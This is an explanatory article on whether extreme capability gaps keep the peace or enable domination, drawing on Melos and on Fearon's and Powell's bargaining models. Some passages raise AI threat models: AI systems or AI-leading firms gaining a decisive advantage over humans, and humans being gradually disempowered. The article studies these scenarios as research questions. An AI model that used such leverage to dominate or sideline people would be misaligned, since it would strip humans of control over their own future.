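# Do extreme capability gaps between groups prevent conflict or make domination easy?

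## What a capability gap is and what would count as peace

A capability gap is a large difference between two groups in what they can do to each other and what they can produce for themselves. The groups may be states, peoples or companies, or, in newer work, humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Scholars of war call roughly equal power between two sides "parity" and a large advantage for one side "preponderance". They have disagreed for decades about which is more peaceful.

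Some people expect a wide capability gap to keep the peace because the stronger side has no need to fight and the weaker side is afraid to. Others expect the stronger side to take what it wants. Powell (1996) describes this dispute among international relations scholars in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*. A. F. K. Organski, who thought a preponderance of power favored peace, wrote that the much stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants". Arnold Wolfers thought a balance of power was safer in the long run because it restrains every state, including those with a peaceful reputation.

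Even on Organski's view, though, the strong side gets what it wants. His prediction is about fighting, so someone who expects the weak to fare badly could still agree with it. Whether a gap prevents fighting is a separate question from what the weaker side has left when nobody fights. People often answer one and assume they have answered the other.

### Melos

The best-known early case is Melos, a small island in the Aegean. In the summer of 416 BC, during the long war between Athens and Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers there. The Melians were Spartan colonists who had refused to join the Athenian empire. They had stayed neutral until Athenian raids on their land turned them hostile. The Athenian envoys offered terms they called moderate, under which Melos would pay tribute as an ally and keep its territory.

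In *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*, a passage from Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, the Athenian envoys dismiss any talk of justice, which they think matters only between equals. Otherwise, in the most familiar English translation, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians ask to remain neutral. The Athenians refuse because their subjects would see a weak island's independence as a sign of Athenian fear. The Melians reply that luck sometimes makes a war more even than the two sides' numbers would, and that Sparta will come to help them.

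Sparta did not come to help. The Athenians walled the city in, and the following winter, after some treachery inside, it surrendered without conditions. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 settlers to live on the island.

The famous line is not necessarily Thucydides' own theory of politics, though readers often take it that way. In *Thucydides Traps*, the ancient historian Morley (2026) points out that most of the general statements in Thucydides' work come from its characters, many of them devious. Thucydides was also in exile at the time and composed the exchange himself, so it is poor evidence of what anyone on Melos said. The siege and its end are better evidence, and they count against the idea that a wide gap keeps the peace, because the Melians fought despite being much weaker. Had they submitted, Athens would have collected its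 tribute and there would have been no siege for Thucydides to record.

### Five outcomes, one of them a war

A very unequal relationship can go at least five ways:

1. Accommodation: the two sides settle without fighting, and the weaker one stays in control of things it values.
2. Coercion: the stronger side threatens, and the weaker one gives way before the threat comes true.
3. Conquest: the stronger side takes what it wants by force.
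4. Being ignored: the stronger side wants nothing the weaker one has, or does not want it enough to bother.
5. Disempowerment without force: the weaker side loses influence over its own future although nobody attacks or threatens it.

Conquest requires fighting, but accommodation, coercion, neglect and quiet disempowerment do not. Anyone who counts only wars will therefore classify all four as peace, though they are very different for the people who live through them. The Melians asked Athens to leave them alone, but Athens tried to coerce them and, after a siege, conquered them. Domination is the stronger side's lasting control over what the weaker side has or may do. It can result from conquest or from a successful threat, so a long peace does not prove that domination is absent.

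In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Schelling describes the difference between conquest and coercion as that between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Force by itself can expel people, kill them or seize their land, because none of that needs their cooperation. A ruler who wants taxes, labour or obedience does need their cooperation, so must threaten them with pain they can still avoid. The threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. Schelling's example is Denmark, which submitted under the threat of violence and came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards.

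Compellence means using a threat to make another side change what it is doing or give something up. For it to work, the victim must also believe the stronger side's assurance, which is a promise not to punish, or demand more from, a side that complies. In *Davos 2026*, an address he gave as prime minister of Canada, Carney (2026) quoted the Athenian line and argued that such promises are worth little to middle-sized countries today. He said that countries go along in the hope that compliance will keep them safe, but it won't. He described a country that bargains alone with a hegemon as engaged in "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". Carney was arguing for a coalition of middle powers and had strong reason to make the alternative look bad, but his description does show how hard it can be to tell accommodation from coercion by looking at the signed agreement.

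A party's disagreement point is what it ends up with if the two sides reach no agreement. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes this from what the party would have had if the other side did not exist. Bargaining protects a party only from ending up below its disagreement point. If the stronger side can impose costs, it can push the weaker side's disagreement point below anything the weaker side had known before, and a deal that both then prefer to no deal may still leave the weaker side worse off than if they had never met. Melos, for example, was independent and paid Athens nothing before the Athenian fleet arrived. Once the fleet had landed, the alternative to a deal was a siege, so tribute was better than no deal but worse than the independence Melos had before. Leverage, the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to impose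 costs on it, keeps a weak party's disagreement point from falling.

Being ignored is sometimes the best a powerless group can hope for, but it depends on what the stronger side happens to want. The Athenians told the Melians that mainland states worried them little, but that an unsubdued island was a constant problem for a naval empire. Their stated concern was therefore Melos's location rather than anything it had done.

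Disempowerment without force is the least familiar of the five. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people's labour and thought. If machines replace that labour, people lose the influence that came from being needed, without any attack or coordinated grab for power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people delegate decisions all the time, and argues that the danger begins when they permanently lose the means to revise the arrangement. All this is still a hypothesis about the future, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual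 scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### A gap in what, and for how long

If the capability gap is fixed, the weaker side can at least expect the terms of a bargain to stay about the same, but if the gap is growing, the stronger side will soon be able to reopen any bargain made now. Much of the formal theory, including Powell's 1996 model, assumes that power is fixed, so applying its results to a growing gap requires further argument.

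It also matters what the gap consists of. A group can be superior in weapons without being superior in wealth, organisation or knowledge, and a lead in one can cancel a deficit in another. A gap that looks extreme when measured in ships and men may therefore be much smaller in combat. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) recounts how Russia's leaders and most European observers felt almost certain in 1904 that Russia could beat Japan. Japan had a far better intelligence service, a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and an army whose recent reforms and training few outsiders understood. Its chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once, and Japan won the war.

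The kind of gap also affects which of the five outcomes is likely. An advantage in weapons affects who would win a fight, while an advantage in production affects whether the stronger side needs the weaker one. If it doesn't, the weaker side has lost much of its leverage before any fighting starts.

AI has revived the question because it could quickly open gaps of both sorts. A state or company far ahead in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all others and keep doing so. Carney already talks of sparing Canada a forced choice between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", where hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres. Non-adopters, meaning people, communities or countries that do not use a technology, by choice or for lack of access, would be on the weaker side of the same gap. The stronger party might also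 be the AI systems themselves. Mohseni observes that earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI was mostly about whether the two would fight. Mohseni instead compares the peaceful bargain with the world before AI, using a model that assumes human leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable. Mohseni defends this assumption but does not derive it.

### The bargaining range

Most modern theory about unequal opponents starts from a simple model in Fearon's article. Fearon wanted to explain why wars happen at all. War is destructive, so two sides that could foresee the result should prefer to agree on it without fighting.

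Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p; otherwise B does. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB. On average, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

Suppose a peaceful split gives A the share x and B the rest, 1 − x. A prefers the split to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently if x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any split between p − cA and p + cB to war. This bargaining range has width cA + cB, so it exists as long as war costs both sides something.

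Fearon illustrates this with two players and $100. They can keep the money if they agree how to share it, or they can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so neither should accept less than $30. Any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight would.

The costs of war in this model are relative to the value of the prize. A state that expects few casualties still has a high cost if it sees little to gain from winning, which may lead a strong state to leave a weak one alone. Fearon also assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the two sides can divide whatever they are disputing. The last assumption looks doubtful for something like the freedom of a city. Fearon answers that states can usually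 add money or other concessions to reach a compromise, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and that domestic politics prevents compromise more often than the nature of the issue does.

Now suppose the gap is extreme. A wins with probability 0.98, and fighting reduces A's payoff by only 0.01 and B's by 0.10. War is worth 1 − 0.98 − 0.10 = −0.08 to B, so B would rather surrender everything, which is worth 0, than fight. A can expect 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97 from a war, so it accepts nothing below 97 per cent. The formula puts the upper end of the range at 1.08, but there is only 1 to divide, so the range runs from 0.97 to 1. A peaceful settlement is therefore possible, but it leaves B with at most 3 per cent.

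B may well keep less. Fearon shows that if A knows B's position exactly and can present B with a fait accompli, A does best to take as much as B will tolerate without fighting. In the $100 game, that would leave B with $30. In the extreme case, B would hand over the entire prize and give up as much as 0.08 more to avoid the war.

In this bare version of the model, a capability gap does nothing to prevent war. Some deal is better for both sides than fighting, however equal or unequal they are, and the gap only determines who gets what. Since real states do fight, something must keep them from finding these deals or from trusting them, and Fearon finds two explanations convincing.

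One is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. If both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give them both that much. They could in principle share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Japan could not convince the Russians in 1904 by telling them how good its army was, because they would have doubted it, and explaining its war plan would have spoiled the plan. Similarly, a state that does not know how much its opponent will tolerate may rationally demand more than is safe, accepting some risk of war for the chance of a larger gain.

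The other is the commitment problem, in which a promise fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. This can happen even when the two sides agree completely about who is stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands from Finland. The Finns refused, largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. The commitment problem also helps explain preventive war, which a state starts because it expects its enemy to be stronger later.

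## Bargaining theory when the gap is fixed

*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) says that the standard textbook view is now the conclusion of the basic bargaining model, that a capability gap affects the terms of a settlement "but not the probability of war". Bueno de Mesquita, in *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models*, accepts this conclusion for cases where everyone knows the distribution of power.

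When each side is unsure how much a war would hurt the other, though, the size of the gap may affect the risk of war. In some formal models a wider gap makes war more likely, in others it makes war less likely, and in others it does neither. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about who sets the demands and what each side has to begin with, and these assumptions account for most of the disagreement.

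### Organski's argument and Wolfers's

Organski's argument is strongest when the size of the demand is fixed. Suppose A wants a border province. The weaker B is, the less it can expect from a war over the province, and below some point it does better by handing the province over. In Organski's words, the weaker side "would be plainly foolish to attempt battle for what it wants". If B gives up the province, A has no need to attack.

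Wolfers was more concerned with the size of the demand. A state has little reason to stop at one province unless it faces an equal and has to consider the harm that resistance would do to it. Quincy Wright, who also favoured balance, applied the argument to a world of only two states. He expected "great instability" unless the two were nearly equal or had frontiers that were far apart or hard to cross.

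Powell thinks each school noticed only one of two opposing effects. As B grows weaker, it becomes readier to accept any particular demand, but A knows this and demands more. The first effect makes war less likely and the second makes it more likely, and nobody can tell by reasoning alone which is larger. Donald Wittman had seen part of the problem in 1979. As Bueno de Mesquita summarises him, a large military advantage need not make a dispute easier to settle, because the terms each side will accept change with its chances of winning.

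### Powell's model

Powell built a model to weigh the two effects. He started from a game by Ariel Rubinstein in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and gave both players the option of fighting. State A holds a share q of some territory and state B holds the rest. One of them proposes a new division. The other can accept it, reject it and make a counteroffer, or attack. Until they agree or fight, each keeps what it has. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, B wins everything otherwise, and the fighting harms both. Both states know p, and it never changes.

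A state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its present share, and satisfied otherwise. Suppose A and B each hold half the territory, and A has a 0.8 chance of winning all of it in a war. If A's losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the territory's value, war is worth 0.7 to A, more than the 0.5 it has, so A is dissatisfied. If its losses would equal 0.4, war is worth only 0.4 and A is satisfied, despite being much stronger. The weaker state can also be dissatisfied. If B has a 0.3 chance of winning but holds only 0.1 of the territory, and its losses would equal 0.1, war is worth 0.2 to B, twice what it has now.

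The two states cannot both be dissatisfied. Their present shares of the territory add up to 1, but war uses up some of the territory's value, so what they expect to get from fighting adds up to less than 1. At least one state must therefore be doing better now than it would in a war.

With full information, this game never ends in war. The satisfied state offers the dissatisfied one just enough territory that it would gain nothing by fighting. In the example where A's cost is 0.1, B gives up another fifth of the territory, which raises A's share to 0.7. B keeps 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 it would get on average from a war, even before subtracting the cost of fighting.

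Powell then supposes that neither state knows the other's cost of fighting, so B can no longer tell how much A needs. A larger offer is more likely to keep the peace but leaves B with less if A accepts it, so B will often choose to run some risk of war. The rules allow endless haggling, but a dissatisfied A either takes B's offer or attacks. Haggling would prolong a division A dislikes, and B will never offer more than it would take to satisfy the toughest opponent it might be facing. If A rejected an offer and kept talking, B would conclude that A was unwilling to fight and would concede nothing.

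To calculate the risk of war, Powell assumes that each state's cost of fighting is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, where 1 is the value of the whole territory. Let d = |p − q| be the distance between A's chance of winning and A's present share. The risk of war is then d − d² when d is at most one half, and one quarter when d is larger. It levels off because, when d is large, B makes whatever offer suits its own costs. B accepts a 50 per cent risk of war if fighting would cost it nothing, and no risk if fighting would cost it the value of the whole territory. The average over all of B's possible costs is 25 per cent. A different range of costs would give a different maximum.

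In this model, the risk of war depends on the mismatch between power and possessions. If the territory is evenly divided at the start, the risk is zero at parity, 9 per cent when A's chance of winning is 0.6, about 19 per cent at 0.75, and 25 per cent when A is certain to win. War is then most likely when power is most unequal, which is the opposite of what Organski expected. If A already holds 90 per cent of the territory, the risk is zero when A's chance of winning is also 90 per cent and 24 per cent when the two sides are evenly matched, which contradicts Wolfers just as much.

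Powell says that war is generally most likely when one state is preponderant, but the danger is greatest when the side with nearly all the power holds little of the territory. If the division of territory already reflects the gap in power, the model predicts peace however extreme the gap is. The weaker side then holds very little, but it doesn't fight because fighting would gain it nothing. An old empire and a province that has long since submitted would be in roughly this position. Melos was close to the opposite extreme, because it had kept its full independence while facing a fleet it had almost no hope of beating.

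Powell shows that the risk of war is lowest where power matches possessions, whatever the states believe about each other's costs, as long as they don't enjoy gambling. The shape of the curve away from that point is less certain and might change if, for example, a state's costs became both smaller and easier to guess as the state grew stronger.

Powell also suggests that the existing division may help explain why statistical studies had produced conflicting results about parity and preponderance. Most had compared states' power without allowing for what each state already had, though he admits he has no good way to measure that. Bueno de Mesquita cites the same article as evidence that relative power may not affect the likelihood of war. This goes too far, because relative power does affect the likelihood of war in Powell's model once the existing division is held constant.

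### Why other models disagree

In a 1992 conference paper, Fearon analysed a simpler game. A makes one demand as a fait accompli, for example by seizing some land, and B must either accept it or go to war to reverse it. Powell reports that Fearon found the risk of war "completely insensitive" to relative power.

The version of the game that Fearon solved in his 1995 article shows why. B's decision depends only on how far A's demand exceeds A's chance of winning. If that chance rises by ten percentage points, B will accept a demand ten points larger, so A raises its demand by that much and faces the same risk of rejection as before.

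Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's 1992 book *War and Reason* comes closest to Organski's conclusion that war is least likely when power is uneven. They model conflict as a game in which chance decides which state moves first. Each state can make a demand, give in to the other's demand or accept things as they are. If both press their demands, each must decide whether to use force. The game can end in no change, one side giving in, negotiations, one side capitulating to an attack, or war.

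In one version of this game, domestic politics fixes the states' demands in advance. If A cannot raise its demand when B weakens, Wolfers's worry no longer applies and Organski's argument holds almost entirely. In the other version, the states choose their demands but also know everything about each other, so war never happens at any distribution of power. Powell objects that Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman never combine chosen demands with uncertainty. A strong state has to weigh a bigger prize against a bigger risk of war only when both are present. Fixed demands may be realistic for a government bound by what its parliament has voted to ask for, but they are a strange assumption for a state that has just discovered it can get more.

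*War and Reason* also makes strong states look peaceful by assuming that the likelier a government is to win, the more political damage it suffers at home for starting a fight. The stronger side therefore bears more of the burden of finding a peaceful solution. Gilligan, reviewing the book, thinks one could just as well argue that a weak government may suffer more, because it was foolish enough to start a war with a stronger country. He suggests the Falklands conflict as an example.

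The game's record is mixed as well. Early tests covered at most 707 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year), all of them European. *A Cross-Validation of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's International Interaction Game* (Bennett and Stam, 2000) extended the test to the whole world from 1816 to 1984. On the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Phil Arena describes the regional results Bennett and Stam reported in a book, *The Behavioral Origins of War*. The game did reasonably well in Europe and somewhat less well in the Middle East and Asia. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was rarer when the game predicted war than when it didn't. Bennett and Stam concluded that the game assumes Western preferences. Arena suspects that leaders in those two regions had more reason to worry about civil war, which the game ignores.

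### When the strong side makes the demand

Two simplified examples help show where the disagreement comes from. In both, there is one offer and no counteroffer, and only one side's cost is uncertain. A is the stronger side, p is A's chance of winning, and the whole prize is worth 1.

In the first example, A makes the demand, as in Fearon's game. War would reduce A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by something between 0 and 0.4, and A considers every value in that range equally likely. With p at 0.6, war is worth 0.5 to A.

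If A demands 0.6, B has no reason to fight even if war would cost it nothing, so A gets 0.6 for certain. If A demands 0.75, B fights only if its cost is below 0.15. The probability of that is 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 per cent, so A can expect 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.66, which is more than the certain 0.6. If A demands 0.9, B fights three times out of four and A's expected payoff falls back to 0.6. A's expected payoff is highest when it demands exactly 0.75.

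If p rises to 0.8, war is worth 0.2 more to A and 0.2 less to B, so A's best demand rises by 0.2 to 0.95 and the risk of war stays at 37.5 per cent. The risk remains the same for every p up to 0.85, where A demands the entire prize. Above 0.85, A can't increase its demand any further, so the risk of war falls as p rises. At p = 0.95, B fights only if its cost is below 0.05, which makes the risk 12.5 per cent. At p = 0.99, the risk is 2.5 per cent.

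In this example, Organski's peace arrives only once the gap is so wide that A demands the whole prize and nearly every B gives in. It also depends on the prize having a limit. If A could also demand B's weapons or its people's labour, it could keep raising its demand, and the risk would stay at 37.5 per cent for longer.

B can't remove this risk just by telling A how much a war would hurt it, because A will expect B to bluff. Fearon's example is July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing, because a bluffing state has more to fear from doing it, but it can also lead to war.

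### When the weak side makes the offer

The second example is closer to Powell's model. The two sides start with half the prize each, and the weak side, B, decides how much to offer. War would cost B 0.1, and B knows only that it would cost A between 0 and 0.4, again with every value equally likely.

At p = 0.5 nothing happens, because A would not gain by fighting, whatever its cost. When p is 0.8, B can offer A 0.8, which A would accept whatever its cost, and keep 0.2. If B concedes nothing, A attacks if its cost is below 0.3, and B's expectation is again 0.2. If B offers 0.65, A attacks only if its cost is below 0.15, a 37.5 per cent chance, and B can expect about 0.26. B does best with the offer of 0.65, a partial concession that still risks an attack.

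| A's chance of winning (p) | Risk of war if A demands | B's share if it gives in | Risk of war if B offers | B's share if A accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 37.5% | 0.35 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 37.5% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.20 | 37.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 37.5% | 0 | 37.5% | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 12.5% | 0 | 37.5% | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 2.5% | 0 | 37.5% | 0.16 |

When p is between 0.5 and 0.65, B offers nothing and hopes A will accept, so the risk of war rises as A gets stronger. From 0.65 upwards, B's concessions grow with A's strength, and the risk stays at 37.5 per cent. At p = 0.99, war is therefore fifteen times as likely as in the example where A makes the demand. B also keeps 0.16 if A accepts, whereas in that example it would keep nothing. Being the only side to make an offer gives a weak state a considerable advantage, and B gives up some of it by risking war.

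All this assumes that B's cost of war is not high. As that cost rises, B makes offers that A is more likely to accept. At a cost of 0.2 the maximum risk of war is 25 per cent, at 0.3 it is 12.5 per cent, and at 0.4 it is zero for every value of p, because B then offers A everything that A could expect to win. (In general the maximum is ½(1 − c/C), where c is the cost to the side making the offer and C is the highest cost the other side might have.) An extreme capability gap would often come with a high cost for the weaker side, so this may well be the more realistic case. It is also bleak for B, which at p = 0.99 avoids war but is left with 1 per cent.

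The same gap can thus be nearly safe or quite dangerous, depending on who proposes, what each side already has and whose costs are uncertain. Who proposes matters less if the two sides can keep talking. In Powell's longer game, the risk is essentially the same whichever state makes the first offer, since the other can always reply. In Fearon's game, A can change the situation without B's consent, and B has to start a war to change it back. A strong state that can simply take things is in A's position, so the first example is the better guide to how it will behave.

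### What the models leave out

Every model here has only two states. Powell considers this the most significant limitation of his own model, because part of the case for balance is that when there are more states, and they are more equal, more alliances could form to stop one from dominating the rest. A weak state may also be counting on an ally, as Melos was. If that help may or may not come, the weak state's chance of winning is uncertain, whereas in these models both sides know that chance.

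Powell also assumes that an agreement leaves the balance of power unchanged. That is wrong for places like the Golan Heights, which strengthen whoever holds them in the next round of bargaining. Fearon takes up this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). He had already noted in his 1995 article that it leads to war only under restrictive conditions. Even the smallest possible transfer of land has to shift the odds of winning a war sharply, because otherwise the two sides can trade land in small pieces and adjust the odds gradually.

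Not everyone accepts that fully informed states never fight. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) treats warfare as a costly form of bargaining and finds that states with complete information about each other can still fight. Bueno de Mesquita counts this as a commitment problem. He also points out that leaders' interests can differ from their countries'. A leader who expects to lose may take risks in a war that make no sense for the country, and such leaders are likely to be on the weaker side.

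Honour is another possible motive for war. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow collected data on wars since 1648 and concluded that rising, great and dominant powers went to war over their standing far more often than over security or material gain. He found no support in his data for balance-of-power theory or for rationalist theories such as Fearon's. His claim is about powerful states, and motives are hard to establish centuries later, so it doesn't settle how the weak behave.

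Bargaining models can partly account for pride. Powell equates resolve with a low cost of fighting, and a proud state can be treated as a highly resolved one. But all these models assume that fighting is itself a net loss for each side, or at least never a gain. A government that would rather lose a war than submit violates that assumption. It will reject any offer that requires it to submit, and it may fight even when its chance of winning is one in a hundred.

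## Bargaining theory when the gap is growing

Powell's 1996 model and others like it hold each side's chance of winning fixed. When that chance is about to change, the commitment problem can lead to war, because the side that will soon be stronger cannot credibly promise to behave later as if it were still weak.

The greatest danger may therefore come while the gap is opening. Once power has shifted, the two sides can settle again, because war is still destructive. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, an online lesson, adds that this settlement may be very bad for the declining side, so that side may fight before the shift happens.

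### A promise the rising side would break

Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period would decide who gets both prizes. The rising side would win a war with probability 0.2 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. A war in either period would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

If the declining side attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. To prevent this, the rising side can offer it all of the first prize, worth 1, but cannot credibly promise any of the second. By then war would be worth only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the declining side, so it would have to accept getting none of it. The declining side attacks because the best peace it can get is worth 1, less than the 1.5 it expects from war.

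The rising side can expect only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from this war. Both would do better if the declining side took all of the first prize and 0.55 of the second, which would give it 1.55 and leave the rising side 0.45. The rising side would promise this now, but in the second period nobody could stop it from keeping the 0.55 for itself.

If the rising side's chance of winning will instead reach only 0.3, the declining side could still expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a later war, so the rising side would have to leave it at least that much. Peace can then be worth up to 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 to the declining side, which is more than the 1.5 it expects from fighting, so it settles. The rising side needs to offer only 0.9 of the first prize to match that 1.5.

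These figures are for the case where the rising side sets the terms in the second period. If the declining side set them instead, it could get everything except what the rising side would expect from a war.

| Rising side's later chance | Declining side's value from fighting now | Best peace if the rising side sets later terms | Best peace if the declining side sets later terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
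| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Depends on who sets the terms |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | War |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | War |

In his 1995 article, Fearon stresses that the declining state in this kind of war fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have a strong hold over the American economy. The United States did not need to know Saddam Hussein's intentions to predict that less competition among oil sellers would raise prices.

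Fearon also applies the argument to 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once it was stronger, it would have been tempted to push because Austria would have had to give way. Fearon doubts that this problem was enough to cause the war, because Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. But he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

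In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell uses the period before the Second World War to show that private information alone does not explain war. If it did, war should become less likely as the two sides learn about each other. Britain kept making concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became more certain of his aims and less willing to satisfy them.

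Powell also thinks that disputes over things that can't be divided are really commitment problems. Two claimants to a throne could avoid the losses of fighting by drawing lots with the same odds that a war would give them, but the loser could still go to war.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with what the two sides would save by avoiding war. Let B be the total value of everything to be divided, now and in the future. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and declining sides can each expect from fighting now, and M₁′ what the rising side can expect from fighting in the next period. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight given to the next period relative to this one.

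The rising side will never accept less than M₁′ later, so the most it can credibly offer today is B − δM₁′. The declining side fights if this is less than M₂. Rearranged, the condition for war is

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left-hand side is the growth in what the rising side can secure by force. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, the value that fighting would waste. In the two-period example, with δ = 1, the rising side's value from war grows from 0.3 to 0.8, and this shift of 0.5 exceeds the surplus of 0.2.

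The condition is simpler when very patient states are dividing a prize that yields the same benefit every year. If war permanently destroys a fraction d of that benefit, the rising side's chance of winning must jump by more than d/(1 − d) to cause a war. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefit, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough. At three tenths, the jump has to exceed 43 points, and at half, no jump is large enough.

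Whether a model predicts war depends heavily on how it represents the cost of fighting. Fearon treats the cost as a one-time loss, which is small compared with a prize that lasts forever, so in his model almost any lasting shift in power can make very patient states fight. Powell assumes permanent damage, which seems more suitable for a war that would ruin the disputed country.

The declining side may already be the weaker one. Suppose its chance of winning is about to fall from 30 per cent to 2 per cent, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of the prize to it. Waiting is worth at most 1 − 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.12, because the stronger side will then accept no less than it could get by fighting. The weaker side therefore does better to fight now, though it will probably lose. Fighting is the better choice only if its chance would otherwise fall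 by more than about 11 percentage points, so a side that starts with a 5 per cent chance has too little to lose by waiting. In Powell's model, an extreme gap removes the weaker side's motive for preventive war, but the motive can be strong while the gap is still widening.

The stronger side may still have a motive to attack if it expects the weaker one to catch up. In the basic model, the size of the shift in power needed for war does not depend on who starts out stronger. Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, changes this by assuming that the stronger side loses less when it fights a weak opponent and that cautious governments prefer wars whose outcome is nearly certain. Under these assumptions, a smaller expected recovery by the weaker side can provoke an attack when the gap is wider.

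Schub's poster for *Unfair Fights* tests this on rivals with nuclear programmes and on large shifts among major powers. The estimated probability of preventive conflict rises by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16 per cent, when a pair is as unequal as the United States and Iraq rather than about as equal as Egypt and Iraq. There were only 113 nuclear cases and 16 major-power shifts. Schub also warns that the original gap may affect which states try to catch up, so the gap may not cause all of the difference.

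Speed matters because a slow rise gives the rising side more time to compensate the other. Still, Krainin (2015) finds that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war climbs from 0.2 to 0.9 over 20 years, war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and both sides value each year's share of the prize 5 per cent less than the previous year's. Fighting at once gives the declining side, on average, 72 per cent of the prize's total value. Even if the rising side let it have everything for 20 years, and after that everything the rising side could not win by force, it would get only about 71 per cent. The total shift is therefore large enough to cause a war, even though no single year's shift is.

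Power can also shift when a state keeps negotiating, because waiting lets its opponent attack first, and attacking first may improve a side's chance of winning. Powell finds that no peaceful division is safe if the gap between a side's chance of winning when it attacks and its chance when it is attacked exceeds d/(1 − d), which is again about 11 percentage points when d is one tenth. Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first explains many wars by itself, because even in July 1914 leaders did not think that one side would attack regardless of how they settled their disputes. He thinks this advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

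A concession can also shift power. In Fearon's 1996 model of strategic territory, as Powell describes it, one state repeatedly demands a little more land. Each demand is just small enough that the other state is no better off fighting. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the states never go to war, but the demands continue until the other state has nothing left.

### When the stronger side prefers to eliminate its opponent

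A strong state may also attack because guarding against a weak one is expensive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower considered what it would take to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely. He feared that the cost "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship, and wondered whether the United States had a duty to start the war at the best moment.

Suppose the stronger side has 90 per cent of two countries' combined resources and would win a war with probability 0.98. War would destroy a tenth of everything, so attacking gives the stronger side an average of 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88 per cent of the original total, each year afterwards. If guarding against the weaker side uses up 5 per cent of the total, peace leaves the stronger side 85 per cent, so it attacks. If guarding uses up 1 per cent, peace leaves it 89 per cent, so it does better by leaving the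 weaker side alone. A few weapons that took a lot of the stronger side's resources to guard against, but would not much reduce its chance of victory, could make the weaker side less safe than having none.

Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, gives another reason a government may try to crush a weak rebel group instead of settling with it. The government does not know whether it can defeat the group. A group that accepts modest terms reveals that it is beatable, and the government then offers it less. Beatable rebels therefore refuse modest terms and fight on as if they were unbeatable. The government cannot learn their strength from negotiations, so it fights to see whether they survive.

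When offers can follow each other quickly, the government fights only if its estimate of the chance that the rebels are beatable exceeds

(discount rate × yearly waste from fighting) ÷ (yearly rate of defeating beatable rebels × yearly price of peace).

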